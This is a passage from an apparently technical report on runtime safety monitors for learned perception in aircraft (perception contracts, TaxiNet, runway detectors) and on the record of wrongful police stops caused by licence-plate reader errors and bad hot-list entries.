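The turn uses 541 of the remaining 600 metres, so the aircraft stays inside the boundary. A cruder monitor that checked only whether the aircraft would still be inside a second later would allow the command at 100 metres, when it would be far too late to turn.

The safe set therefore has to be the *recoverable region*, the states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), safe switching is limited by how well this region is known. Engineers can calculate switching conditions in advance, so checking them in flight takes little computation, but a cautious estimate of the region makes the backup take over unnecessarily.

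Some designs do not require a proven backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so the backup can be a neural network too. In the paper's case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

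None of this depends on whether the untrusted controller is learned. The switch would treat a badly designed hand-written controller in the same way.

### When the monitor's position is wrong

The boundary monitor relies on an estimate of the aircraft's position. Suppose that estimate comes from a camera system that overestimates the distance to the boundary by 100 metres. The monitor passes the command at a measured 650 metres and switches to the backup at a measured 600. The true distance is then only 500 metres, but the turn needs 541, so the aircraft crosses the boundary by 41 metres even though the monitor, switch and backup have all worked as designed. The pitch loop with the faulty sensor failed in the same way.

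Engineers could increase the 20-metre allowance if they knew how large the errors can be. Control theory has long dealt with sensor noise, usually by assuming that errors are random and independent of each other. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) points out that errors from learned perception can be heavily biased and can depend on where the vehicle is. Its method uses recorded pairs of true and perceived states to estimate a region that very probably contains the true state, then searches for a controller that can cope with that uncertainty.

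The search can fail if the perception system produces the same output for two very different states. For example, if a taxiway and a runway produced identical position estimates, no controller could choose correctly from the estimate alone. When the search fails, the method lists the perceived states that caused the failure so that developers can improve the perception system.

### Perception contracts

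A *perception contract* specifies the permitted error as a set of estimates for each true state of the aircraft. If *x* is the true state, *M(x)* is the set of estimates that the perception system may give there. *Refining Perception Contracts* requires two things of a contract:

- **Conformance.** In every environment the contract covers, the estimate is always in *M(x)*.
- **Correctness.** The aircraft meets its safety requirement if guidance receives any estimates from these sets, including the worst possible sequence.

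Correctness and conformance together imply that the real system is safe. Analysts can prove correctness without examining the network, because it concerns the aircraft's motion and its hand-written controller. Conformance concerns the network, and testers can check it on images for which they know the true position.

A simplified steering system shows how such a proof works. Once a second, the controller removes half of the aircraft's estimated sideways distance from the centreline. If the true distance is *x* and the estimate is *x̂*, the next distance is $x - \hat{x}/2$. The contract allows the estimate to be wrong by up to 2 metres, so

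$$|x_{\text{next}}| \le \frac{|x|}{2} + 1$$

An aircraft that starts 4 metres from the centreline will be at most 3 metres away after one second, 2.5 after two and 2.25 after three, so it is never more than 4 metres away. On the 15-metre runway used earlier, the wheels leave the surface if the aircraft is 6 metres off the centreline, so this proves that it stays on the runway. The proof covers every cause of error and every order in which errors might occur. If the contract allowed errors of 7 metres, the distance could grow towards 7 metres and the proof would fail.

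Realistic contracts are more complicated because errors vary along the approach. *Refining Perception Contracts* builds them from data by sampling aircraft states and lighting conditions, running the real perception software on simulated images, and fitting a typical estimate for each state. It then sets a radius around that estimate wide enough to include a chosen share of the software's estimates. The typical estimate can differ from the true value, so a contract can allow for a consistent bias.

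Next, an algorithm calculated every state the aircraft could reach if its estimates stayed within the contract. If any of these states were outside the safe corridor, the algorithm divided the starting positions into smaller groups, removed lighting conditions with large errors and recalculated. It repeated this until it proved safety for the remaining conditions or found a starting position from which the aircraft left the corridor.

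The researchers tried this on a simulated landing aircraft and on a simulated drone flying through gates.

| | Landing | Drone and gates |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the system's state | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, direction of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
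| Safe flights in the conditions kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the conditions removed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The landing study also found a hazard that a list might have missed. When the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway and ambient light was near normal, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. At the same sun angle but in much weaker ambient light, the system worked because the sun made up for the dimness. Neither a rule to avoid low sun nor a rule to require good light would have described the safe conditions correctly.

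The results do not prove that the real software is safe, because the theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. Only 98.6% did, so about 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates in each simulated landing violated it. One of the 30 landings left the region that the calculation had marked as reachable, although it stayed within the safety limits. The landings still suggest that the controller tolerates occasional violations.

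The simulated aircraft also flew at 10 metres per second, much slower than most aeroplanes land. The contract applies only while conditions resemble those sampled, and *Refining Perception Contracts* lists dataset shift as a limitation. For example, a contract derived from changes in light does not bound the errors from snow.

The contract starts from the true state, but an aircraft in flight has only the estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, reversed the mapping with a network that takes an estimate and returns a region that should contain the true value. On test data, the true value was outside that region less than 0.2% of the time. They used the network to land a real quadcopter within a box 10 centimetres wide, where a controller without the region failed.

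The perception software in that experiment consisted of standard library routines that locate a printed marker. Most of its error came from combining data from a camera and a motion-tracking system whose clocks were not synchronised, so conventional perception can also need a contract.

### How TaxiNet leaves the runway

Another way to study a camera-guided aircraft is to start with the accident and work backwards. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) does this for TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. A short hand-written formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

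They sampled about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud, rendered the camera's view of each in a flight simulator, and recorded how TaxiNet would steer. They then trained a second network to estimate how close the aircraft would come to the runway's edge during the next 10 seconds. At Grant County airport in Washington state, where the limit was 10 metres from the centreline, this value is

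$$V = \min_{0 \le t \le 10\text{ s}} \big(10 - |\text{distance from centreline at time } t|\big)$$

If *V* is zero or less, the aircraft reaches the limit, and the image at its starting position counts as a failure image. The analysis took about 15 hours, while the researchers estimate that simulating a million complete journeys would have taken 70 days. The second network is an approximation, so the method finds likely failures but does not prove that the rest are safe.

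Many of the failure images came from positions near the runway's edge, especially with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the camera had a poor view of the centreline. Others showed a marking along the side of the runway, which TaxiNet mistook for the centreline and steered towards. In the morning, this error took the aircraft off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position. From other positions, the aircraft failed only at night, because the darkness hid the real centreline.

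The size of a perception error did not reliably predict whether the aircraft would fail. From some positions, TaxiNet's first error was large but the aircraft recovered, probably because the controller could correct for it. From others, the first error was small but the aircraft still left the runway. TaxiNet makes a new estimate for every image, so the outcome depends on the whole series of errors, the room available and the images that follow. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) proposes measuring both the sensor's error and the probability that a taxiing aircraft stays within its permitted distance from the centreline.

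Chakraborty and colleagues used the failure images to train a detector to warn of failure using a single image. They trained it on morning and night images from three airports, then tested it on evening images from those three airports and two others. They set its threshold to catch 99.5% of failure images. The figures below are for clear evenings.

| Airport | In the training data? | Failure images caught | All images classified correctly |
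|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson, Alaska | Yes | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% | 72.3% |

The detector caught nearly all the failure images, but at San Francisco it got more than a quarter of all images wrong, almost always by flagging a safe one. At Newark it missed its target. The statistical guarantee behind the 99.5% applies only if new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. The detector also did poorly on yellow lines that confused TaxiNet at one of the new airports. No training runway had yellow lines, so the detector's data had the same kind of gap as TaxiNet's.

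When the detector gave a warning, one fallback steered by GPS instead of the camera. Another reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. Slowing down cut the share of starting conditions that led to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%. But at 25 images a second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, which may be too long if it is already pointing at a nearby edge.

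### Gates around a runway detector

A landing system can check the detector's output before using it. The health monitor that Durand and colleagues describe does some of this checking, and the aircraft also compares the output with the ILS and with combined GPS and inertial sensors. The table gives examples of what each check could catch or miss.

| Check | Would stop | Could let through |
|---|---|---|
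| Confidence of at least 0.7 | A faint, doubtful detection | A taxiway marked with high confidence |
| Geometric consistency | Corners that no view of the runway could produce | Corners that all shift together |
| No sudden jump in position | A switch from the runway to a motorway between frames | An error that grows slowly |
| Agreement with ILS or GPS | A position far from the other estimate | Any error while the other source is unavailable |

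*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) develops the geometric check in detail, adapting it from a technique that GPS receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. The network outputs the positions of the runway's four corners and an uncertainty for each. Software calculates the camera position and angle that best fit those corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that viewpoint. If the two sets of corners differ by too much for the stated uncertainties, the software rejects the whole result.

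The check works because four corners give eight measurements, two for each corner, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. In one example the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No camera position fitted both that end and the correctly marked near end, so the check caught the error. Across the validation images, it also clearly separated normal results from artificial errors of this size.

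If all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, though, the check fails completely, because the wrong corners fit a wrong camera position exactly and there is no disagreement to detect. The check also depends on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. If those estimates are too high, more faults will pass, and if they are too low, there will be more false alarms.

### How well monitors work on runway images

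Gates are useful only if they stop more bad outputs than good ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors around a runway detector on 2,212 simulated images. The first used position data from other sensors to check whether the aircraft was within the permitted approach path. The second compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training data. The third compared the detector's internal activity with its activity during correct detections.

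The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict definition of a correct box. Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of these errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images.

| Outcome with all three monitors | Share of all images |
|---|---|
| Wrong result, rejected | 9.7% |
| Wrong result, accepted | 10.5% |
| Correct result, rejected | 31.1% |
| Correct result, accepted | 48.7% |

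The monitors accepted 59.2% of the images, and the detector was wrong on about 18% of those, compared with about 20% without monitors. The results that reached the rest of the system were therefore only slightly more reliable. The monitors stopped 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have stopped about 41%.

The monitor that used data from inside the detector did better than the other two. About 38% of the images it rejected contained errors, compared with just over 20% for each of the others. The comparison is a little unfair to the approach-path monitor, which is meant to reject positions the detector wasn't designed for, even if the detector works there. Dario and colleagues also chose a simple image monitor to illustrate the idea. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

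Fog made the trade-off worse. In the heaviest artificial fog, the image monitor stopped nearly all the errors but also rejected correct results on 67% of the images. A landing system with this monitor would be safer in fog mainly because it would rarely operate. With medium frosted-glass blur, the same monitor missed most of the errors.

A newer approach examines which features the detector has found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) address cases in which a network misses the features it needs even though the image is within the operating domain and several networks agree. They broke a runway network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns. They treated a pattern as content, such as runway edges, if it behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and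 otherwise as style, such as haze or colour.

The monitor uses 34 of these patterns to decide whether to trust the output. On an artificial dataset, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it correctly ranked 96% of pairs containing one image it should accept and one it should reject. The score is promising, but how many good images the monitor would reject in flight depends on where engineers set the threshold and how closely real approaches resemble the test data.

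### Failures that two checks share

Redundancy works best when the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each miss the runway on one approach in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss it on one approach in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's failures come from conditions that make both fail, such as snow, both will miss it on about one approach in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

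Training several copies of a network does not make them independent. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting values and treated disagreement between them as a warning. In some positions all five were confidently wrong without triggering a warning, and in others they triggered one although the aircraft was safe. D'Amour and colleagues had found that copies of a classifier could differ sharply on unusual images, but such copies can still share their worst mistakes.

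Adding a second copy of hand-written software doesn't protect against a flaw that both copies share, either. A second copy of the Mars Polar Lander's program would have shut the engines down at the same moment as the first, because both would have lacked the same requirement.

A different kind of sensor is a better check. A radio altimeter measures height without using the camera image, so snow on the runway markings should not cause the same error in both. But it cannot tell the runway from a taxiway beside it, which is at almost the same height. GPS could, but only when it is available and accurate enough. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A monitor that has to decide whether the image shows a runway needs much the same ability as the detector.

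Monitors can avoid this by checking something simpler. For example, a monitor can confirm that the aircraft is high enough for its distance from the airport without recognising a runway, provided that another sensor supplies the distance. The case for outside safeguards is therefore strong for hazards that independent sensors can measure, such as low height or high speed, but much weaker for landing on the wrong strip of tarmac when the camera is the only source of position.

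### When the backup is not safe

At cruising height, an aircraft with a doubtful camera estimate can hold its course while the crew looks for another source of guidance. On approach, the usual backup is to stop descending and climb away. An aircraft that is sinking at 3 metres per second, takes 2 seconds to respond and then takes another 2 seconds to stop sinking will lose about 9 metres. If the monitor raises the alarm at a height of 5 metres, the aircraft will touch the ground even if the switch to the backup works. This contact may be harmless on the runway but dangerous beside it.

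The switch therefore has to act earlier, while the aircraft can still climb safely, so the monitor must also detect the error earlier. The monitor cannot treat closeness to the ground alone as unsafe, as a collision-avoidance system might, because the aircraft is supposed to land.

Climbing away only postpones the landing. If jamming has disabled GPS and the airport has no working ILS, the next approach will depend on the same camera in the same weather. Climbing away is therefore a safe backup only if the aircraft has enough fuel to reach an airport where it can land by other means. Frequent false alarms would use up that fuel, so the monitors' high rejection rates can become a safety problem as well as an inconvenience.

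### What a plate reader could fall back on

The simplest backup for a police plate reader is to give no alert. This is always possible, whereas an aircraft may be too low for its backup to work. But it leaves the other hazard, that a wanted vehicle drives on. A better backup might be to show the officer the match marked as unconfirmed. The officer could then check records or follow the car, but not stop it. The switch would allow a stop only after separate checks had confirmed the match.

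Those checks would need to be independent of the first reading. The same model might repeat its mistake on the next photograph, particularly if a dirty bolt makes an 8 look like a B in both. Comparing the car's make and colour with the registration record would catch many misread plates, because the misread number usually belongs to a different car, but it would not catch an outdated hot-list entry.

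Perception contracts transfer less well to licence-plate reading. A controller can often tolerate a 1-metre error in an aircraft's position estimate, because the aircraft is still close to the estimated position. But a plate reading with one wrong character can identify a completely different vehicle, so the rest of the system cannot treat it as a small error.

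## Plate-reader errors: could they have been listed in advance?

Police plate readers offer a practical test of the pessimistic view that learned perception fails in ways no list made in advance would include. American police have used them since at least the late 1990s, and their mistakes appear in newspapers and court files. If the view is right, those records should include stops that a careful analyst could not have anticipated.

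### The record of wrongful stops

The fullest public collection of cases is the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The Institute is a law firm that represents residents suing San Jose, California, and Norfolk, Virginia, over their plate readers, so it has a side in the debate. It searched media reports and court records for cases since 2018, leaving out toll cameras, traffic cameras and readers mounted on vehicles. It published the review on 1 July 2026 and updated it on 20 July, when it counted at least 27 cases, most of them since 2023. The Institute has since extended the list to 37 entries, the latest from September. One entry is a two-year total of alerts from Roseville, California, which leaves 36 separate incidents.

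Machine errors accounted for about a third of the 27 cases. In the rest, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted the system's output. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before discovering the mistake.

These shares describe stops that reached a newspaper or a court. A driver whom police stop politely and release after five minutes is unlikely to contact either, so police probably draw guns in a smaller share of all false stops. The list also omits misreads that a dispatcher notices before a stop, so it doesn't measure how often readers make mistakes. The Institute's staff expect they have missed many cases. The only place they found that regularly published its errors was Oak Park, Illinois, which used cameras from Flock Safety, the leading US supplier. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem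 in at least a third of the stops prompted by a Flock alert.

In a separate six-month investigation for *When license plate readers get it wrong*, CBS News verified more than a dozen wrongful stops and found that machine and human errors often combined.

### Five kinds of error

The Institute's list describes each of the 36 incidents in a sentence or two. The table below uses those descriptions to group the incidents by cause. The counts are approximate, and several incidents might belong in a different row if fuller accounts were available.

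| Kind of error | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusable characters | 7 | In Toledo, Ohio, a reader took a 7 for a 2 |
| Unusual plate format | 2 | Two Range Rovers had small digits in the middle of their plates |
| Missing state or plate type | 2 | In Aurora, Colorado, a family's plate matched that of a Montana motorcycle |
| Stale or wrong list entry | 11 | In Hercules, California, a recovered rental car was still listed as stolen |
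| Misuse of a correct reading or sighting | 14 | In San Diego, police arrested people in a car that resembled the one they wanted |

Confusions between characters were the easiest errors to foresee. In one case a reader took an O for a zero, and the digital-rights group EFF describes a 3 read as a 7 and a confusion between H and M. Dirt contributed to one misread, and a sheriff's office blamed another on a tinted plate cover. Drivers sometimes alter plates deliberately, which can cause missed vehicles and false alerts. Before selling a reader, a developer can run it on thousands of known plates and count how often it mistakes each character for every other. Although the counts can't predict which driver will be affected, they will show which pairs of characters need a second look.

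The harm was out of proportion to the error. Police in Toledo set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours. According to a lawsuit cited by CBS News, officers in Española, New Mexico, handcuffed a 12-year-old after a plate reader misread the final 2 on her sister's plate as a 7.

Errors from **a missing state or plate type** were also foreseeable, since anyone designing the database would know that two states can issue plates with the same characters. In Aurora in 2020, officers made a mother and her family, including a six-year-old girl, lie face down on hot pavement at gunpoint. The city later paid a $1.9 million settlement. The Institute for Justice lists this case as a misread, but CBS News describes a Colorado plate that police matched to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. If the characters were the same, better character recognition would not have prevented the mistake. In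 Sedgwick County, Kansas, the camera did not distinguish a temporary plate from a permanent one.

**Stale and wrong list entries** do not involve the learned component. In 2018, police held Brian Hofer and his younger brother at gunpoint because the list still showed a recovered rental car as stolen. Officers in Greenville, South Carolina, detained two women in 2022 for the same reason. Police repeatedly stopped each of three Colorado drivers after officers had put the wrong plate on a hot list. FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) reports that a woman lost two jobs because of a similar error in Milwaukee.

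**Misuse of a correct reading** led to the longest detentions. San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they searched Flock's records by the car's appearance and found a genuine sighting of a different Alfa Romeo. Marx and Hargrove (2026) report in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man* that one of that car's occupants spent nearly a month in jail, although his lawyer says he was five miles from the crime. A witness had also picked him out in a kerbside line-up.

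Near Denver, a police sergeant treated sightings of a woman's car as proof that she had stolen a $25 package from a porch. She is now suing the police and Flock Safety, according to *Denver woman sues police, Flock Safety after being falsely accused* (Prentzel and Lenz, 2026). Reason's *Flock cameras and license plate readers are everywhere* (2026) describes another woman's seven months of legal trouble after police used Flock to identify the wrong car.

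Smith and colleagues would call these outputs accurate but hazardous. People usually discover a misread plate by looking at the car's bumper. But a correct photograph of a similar car will look just as convincing when someone checks it again, and the accused driver may need an alibi to disprove the accusation.

Some officers also misuse accurate readings on purpose, and better perception would make this abuse easier. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) now lists 279 incidents, many of which involve officers tracking partners, former partners or colleagues.

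### The Range Rover stops

The two Range Rover cases are the best candidates for an error that nobody would have listed in advance. Both involved New Jersey's plates for car manufacturers, which have two full-size digits, two smaller digits and three letters. Jaguar Land Rover lends journalists several cars whose plates differ only in the small digits. One of these plates, 34 03 DTM, went missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company reported the loss, and the plate was entered in the police database as 34 DTM.

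On 28 June 2026, a Flock camera in Plymouth, Minnesota, photographed a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM and sent police an alert for 34 DTM. The driver was a motoring journalist, Joel Feder. According to the Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026), an officer looked up 34 DTM in the national crime database and found that it was a manufacturer's plate reported lost. Officers found the car outside a shop, waited for the driver to return and boxed it in.

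Feder (2026), in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, describes four police cars and officers with their hands on their guns. Police told him they had been tracking the car for days but kept losing it because he parked it in his garage. When he asked for the evidence, an officer showed him the camera's photograph on a phone, and the plate clearly read 34 10 DTM. The police understood the mistake after more than an hour and a call to Jaguar Land Rover. An officer also told Feder that police were tracking four other cars in Minnesota with plates of the same pattern.

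The same thing soon happened to another motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, whom a police officer stopped in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. The Institute for Justice dates the stop to June, but when he was stopped Esterdahl had already read Feder's article, which appeared on 8 July. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* reports that the stop lasted an hour, partly because the officer searched the police computer without finding the identification number of the car, which had never been sold to the public.

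Accounts of the original report differ. Feder and the Plymouth police said the Los Angeles Police Department took it, but Jalopnik says the county sheriff did. Jalopnik also says the entry listed the plate as stolen, while the Plymouth officer's search showed it as lost.

The more important dispute is whether the camera misread anything. Feder believed that it had ignored the small digits, and Tom's Hardware repeated this explanation. Flock's spokesman, Joshua Thomas, said that the software had read the plate correctly. He said that the hot list contained 34 DTM, the camera found those characters on the car, and extra characters did not prevent a match. Bruce Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes Thomas as saying that the system would have sent the alert even if the 10 had been full size. Thomas said that police want alerts for partial matches because a witness may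 remember only part of a plate.

The text that the reader produced before the database search would show which step failed. If it was 34DTM, the reader dropped two characters, and the developers need to train it on plates with small digits. If it was 3410DTM, the reader read the plate correctly and the matching rule was too loose. The police report mentions an "incomplete plate number in the alert", and Thomas said that the software returned "34 DTM". Both fit either explanation, because the alert may have displayed the list entry instead of the reading.

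The wrong database entry contributed to the alert in both versions. If the database had contained 3403DTM and the system had required an exact match, neither 34DTM nor 3410DTM would have triggered an alert.

Nobody would have predicted the whole sequence, from the photo shoot to the shop in Minnesota, but an analyst would not have needed to predict it to list the errors behind it. The HAZOP guide word "part of" leads an analyst to ask what happens if the reader, or the clerk who enters a plate, leaves out some of the characters. New Jersey's manufacturer plates are also a known design, and a developer could collect examples of every design the states issue.

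### A list drawn up in 2022

Anyone can invent categories to fit cases that have already happened, so a harder test is whether an earlier list would have covered later cases. The Institute's list has five incidents from before 2023: a character obscured by dirt, the Aurora stop, two recovered rental cars and one plate that officers had entered wrongly. An analyst who used only these five to write a list of causes at the end of 2022 would have covered misread characters, missing states and plate types, and bad list entries.

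By the sorting above, the analyst's list would have covered 15 of the next 31 incidents. Of the other 16, 14 concern what police inferred from a sighting, and two are the Range Rover incidents. For those two, the analyst would have listed the possibility of a wrong entry, but not the small digits.

A list based only on past incidents would therefore have missed about half of the later ones, but nearly all of those it missed concern policing, not perception. Only the Range Rover cases might show a learned component failing in a new way, and Flock denies that it failed. This is evidence against the pessimistic view as it applies to plate readers.

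The result is much weaker evidence about runway detectors, because governments design plates for people to read, each plate has one correct text, and the characters come from a small set. The record also contains only errors that led police to somebody. It would omit any wanted cars that plate readers missed for reasons nobody has thought of, because no innocent driver would have complained.

A complete list of causes would still not show how often each one occurs. Two cities have published figures that help with this.

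### Roseville and the base rate

The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars or cars linked to felonies. It reports that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

The headline of Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* puts the cameras' success rate at only 29%, presenting a figure for alerts as if it covered all plate readings. The 29% excludes the many plates the cameras read that matched nothing on the hot list.

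A high share of false alerts is possible even with an accurate reader, because wanted vehicles are rare. Four quantities determine the share:

- *w* is the proportion of passing vehicles that are wanted.
- *m* is the probability that the reader misreads the plate of a vehicle that is not wanted.
- *h* is the probability that a misread plate matches an entry on the hot list.
- *s* is the probability that a wanted vehicle triggers an alert.

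For a misread to cause a false alert, the vehicle must be unwanted, the reader must get its plate wrong, and the wrong text must match an entry. The proportion of vehicles for which all this happens is (1 − *w*)*mh*. The proportion that trigger true alerts is *ws*. The false share of all alerts is then

$$\text{false share} = \frac{(1-w)\,m\,h}{(1-w)\,m\,h + w\,s}$$

With the invented values *w* = 0.00005, *m* = 0.01, *h* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.95, 50 of a million passing vehicles are wanted, and they trigger about 47.5 alerts. The reader misreads about 10,000 of the others, and 100 of those misreads match the hot list. So although the reader gets 99% of plates right, about 68% of the alerts are false.

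| Change to the invented values | False alerts per million vehicles | True alerts per million vehicles | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 47.5 | 68% |
| Every wanted vehicle triggers an alert (*s* = 1) | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Twice as many vehicles are wanted (*w* = 0.0001) | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| Misreads become ten times rarer (*m* = 0.001) | 10 | 47.5 | 17% |
| A misread is twice as likely to match (*h* = 0.02) | 200 | 47.5 | 81% |

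With the other values unchanged, a misread rate of about 1.2% would produce Roseville's 71%, so the 71% is compatible with a reader that is right almost 99% of the time. This is not an estimate of the real misread rate, because nobody has published the other three values for Roseville.

The last row of the table matters because police can raise *h*. According to the Institute for Justice, some officers enter several versions of the same plate, partly to allow for misreads. This helps the plate reader find the wanted car, but it also gives every other car more entries to match by mistake. Partial matching has a similar effect.

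The formula also assumes that misreads are spread across many vehicles, but some of Roseville's were not. Jalopnik reports that the cameras kept reading an 8 as a 9 on one resident's plate, and the misread number matched a wanted vehicle each time. A car that passed a camera twice a day for two years would pass it about 1,460 times, so a few such cars could account for much of the total. Officers have learned to ignore alerts for this plate, so they could miss a real one if somebody steals the car.

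Flock attributed the misreads partly to Roseville's unusual installation. The city wanted to photograph only the backs of vehicles to avoid recording faces. Flock also said that the hardware was older and that the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than it usually recommends. If so, this was a foreseeable case of covariate shift, because Flock knew which positions it recommended. Carscoops (2026) describes internal emails showing that Flock's engineers had worked on the recurring misreads.

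### What a 93% capture rate leaves out

Flock has claimed accuracy figures from 93% to 99% at different times. The Institute for Justice describes the lower claim as meaning that Flock accurately captures 93 of every 100 passing plates. Since Flock advertises more than 20 billion readings a month, the Institute concludes that over a billion of them must be wrong. Jalopnik applies the 99% figure to the same total and gets 200 million wrong readings a month.

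A camera can miss a plate without misreading it. A lorry may block the view, the software may not find the plate in the image, or it may discard a low-confidence reading. These failures produce no text, so they cannot match the hot list. They are also unlikely to be among the 20 billion readings, so the Institute was wrong to treat every plate outside the 93% as a misread and take 7% of that total.

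With the invented values for *w*, *h* and *s*, the 93% claim is compatible with very different numbers of false alerts. If the reader misreads the other seven plates in every 100, *m* is 0.07 and about 94% of alerts are false. If it produces no text for those seven, *m* is zero and misreads cause no false alerts. Estimating *m* would require Flock to publish how many plates its cameras misread, separately from how many they fail to read.

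It also matters whether an accuracy figure refers to characters or whole plates. If a reader gets each character right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will read a whole seven-character plate correctly only about 93% of the time (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93). Flock may not have calculated its figures per character, but a buyer comparing two suppliers would need to ask which measure each one uses.

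### Correct readings in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the police department's cameras made 210,568,103 readings. In that time, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate matches to a listed plate, but further investigation showed that the vehicles were not stolen, a problem that no misread rate would reveal.

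News coverage described the auditors' findings inaccurately. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* blamed Flock's cameras, but the 161 alerts came from in-car cameras made by Axon. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* says that police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the auditors counted alerts and did not report how many led to a stop.

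Police recovered 337 stolen vehicles after Axon alerts in the same period, about two for each of the 161 alerts on cars that were not stolen. This comparison is more informative than dividing 161 by the 210 million readings, because the readings came from all the department's cameras, while the outcomes came only from Axon's system, and most of the cars were never on any list. The ratio is still uncertain because Axon's software records "no action taken" unless an officer chooses something else, and several officers often recorded different outcomes for one incident. The auditors warn that their data are not a complete or accurate measure of what police did.

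The likely cause is slow record-keeping. An entry in California's state database stays until the agency that made it removes it, and the county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically. According to 404 Media, the police department said in its response to the audit that such alerts generally result from delays by other agencies or by owners. The department's own manual entries expire after three days. Automatic expiry removes stale entries even if nobody remembers to delete them, but it also removes entries for cars that are still missing.

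The formula can include bad entries. Let *e* be the proportion of passing vehicles that are on the list by mistake. Even if the reader never made an error, the false share would be

$$\frac{e}{e+w}$$

If 10 vehicles per million were wrongly listed and 50 were really wanted, one alert in six would be false. After the audit, the city let its contract with Flock expire, which Flock calls a pause, according to Biometric Update. A new supplier's cameras would search the same lists, so the share of false alerts would not change.

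### Checking the alert

A person is supposed to catch these errors before a stop. Roseville has one of the more thorough procedures:

1. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted.
3. Officers look for the vehicle, read its physical plate and repeat the number to the dispatcher.
4. They stop the vehicle only after confirming that there is still an active criminal violation.

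None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop, which is a good result. If the misreads were independent, this would suggest that the check fails for fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of them. Repeated alerts for the same car weaken the evidence, because officers who already know the car do not need to check carefully.

The two main checks catch different errors.

| Kind of error | Comparing the car's plate with the list entry | Asking the agency that listed the plate |
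|---|---|---|
| Confusable characters | Catches it if the plate is legible | Does not help, because the entry is genuine |
| Unusual format | Catches it if someone notices the extra characters | Helps only if the agency consults the original report |
| Missing state or plate type | Catches it if the entry includes both | Helps if the agency describes the wanted vehicle |
| Stale or wrong entry | Does not help, because the plate matches | Catches it if the agency's own records are right |
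| Misuse of a correct sighting | Does not help | Does not help |

Hofer, whom police had stopped over the rental car, made the same point to CBS News, saying that comparing plates is necessary but not enough when the database itself is wrong.

A check can repeat the error it should catch, as happened in the Plymouth stop. The officer looked up 34 DTM, the text in the alert, and the database confirmed that it was listed. A search for 3410DTM, the text on the car, would have tested the alert. Flock's Thomas said that the company tries to train officers to compare the alert with the plate. The photograph was available, and the officer's search had already shown that 34 DTM was listed as lost, yet the police still treated the driver as a possible car thief.

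Officers sometimes skip the check. EFF says that none of the officers double-checked the alert in the case where the reader mistook a 3 for a 7. In Los Angeles, policy requires officers only to "attempt" to verify an alert before a stop. The alert does not immediately show why the plate is listed, so they have to look up the reason, possibly while following the car.

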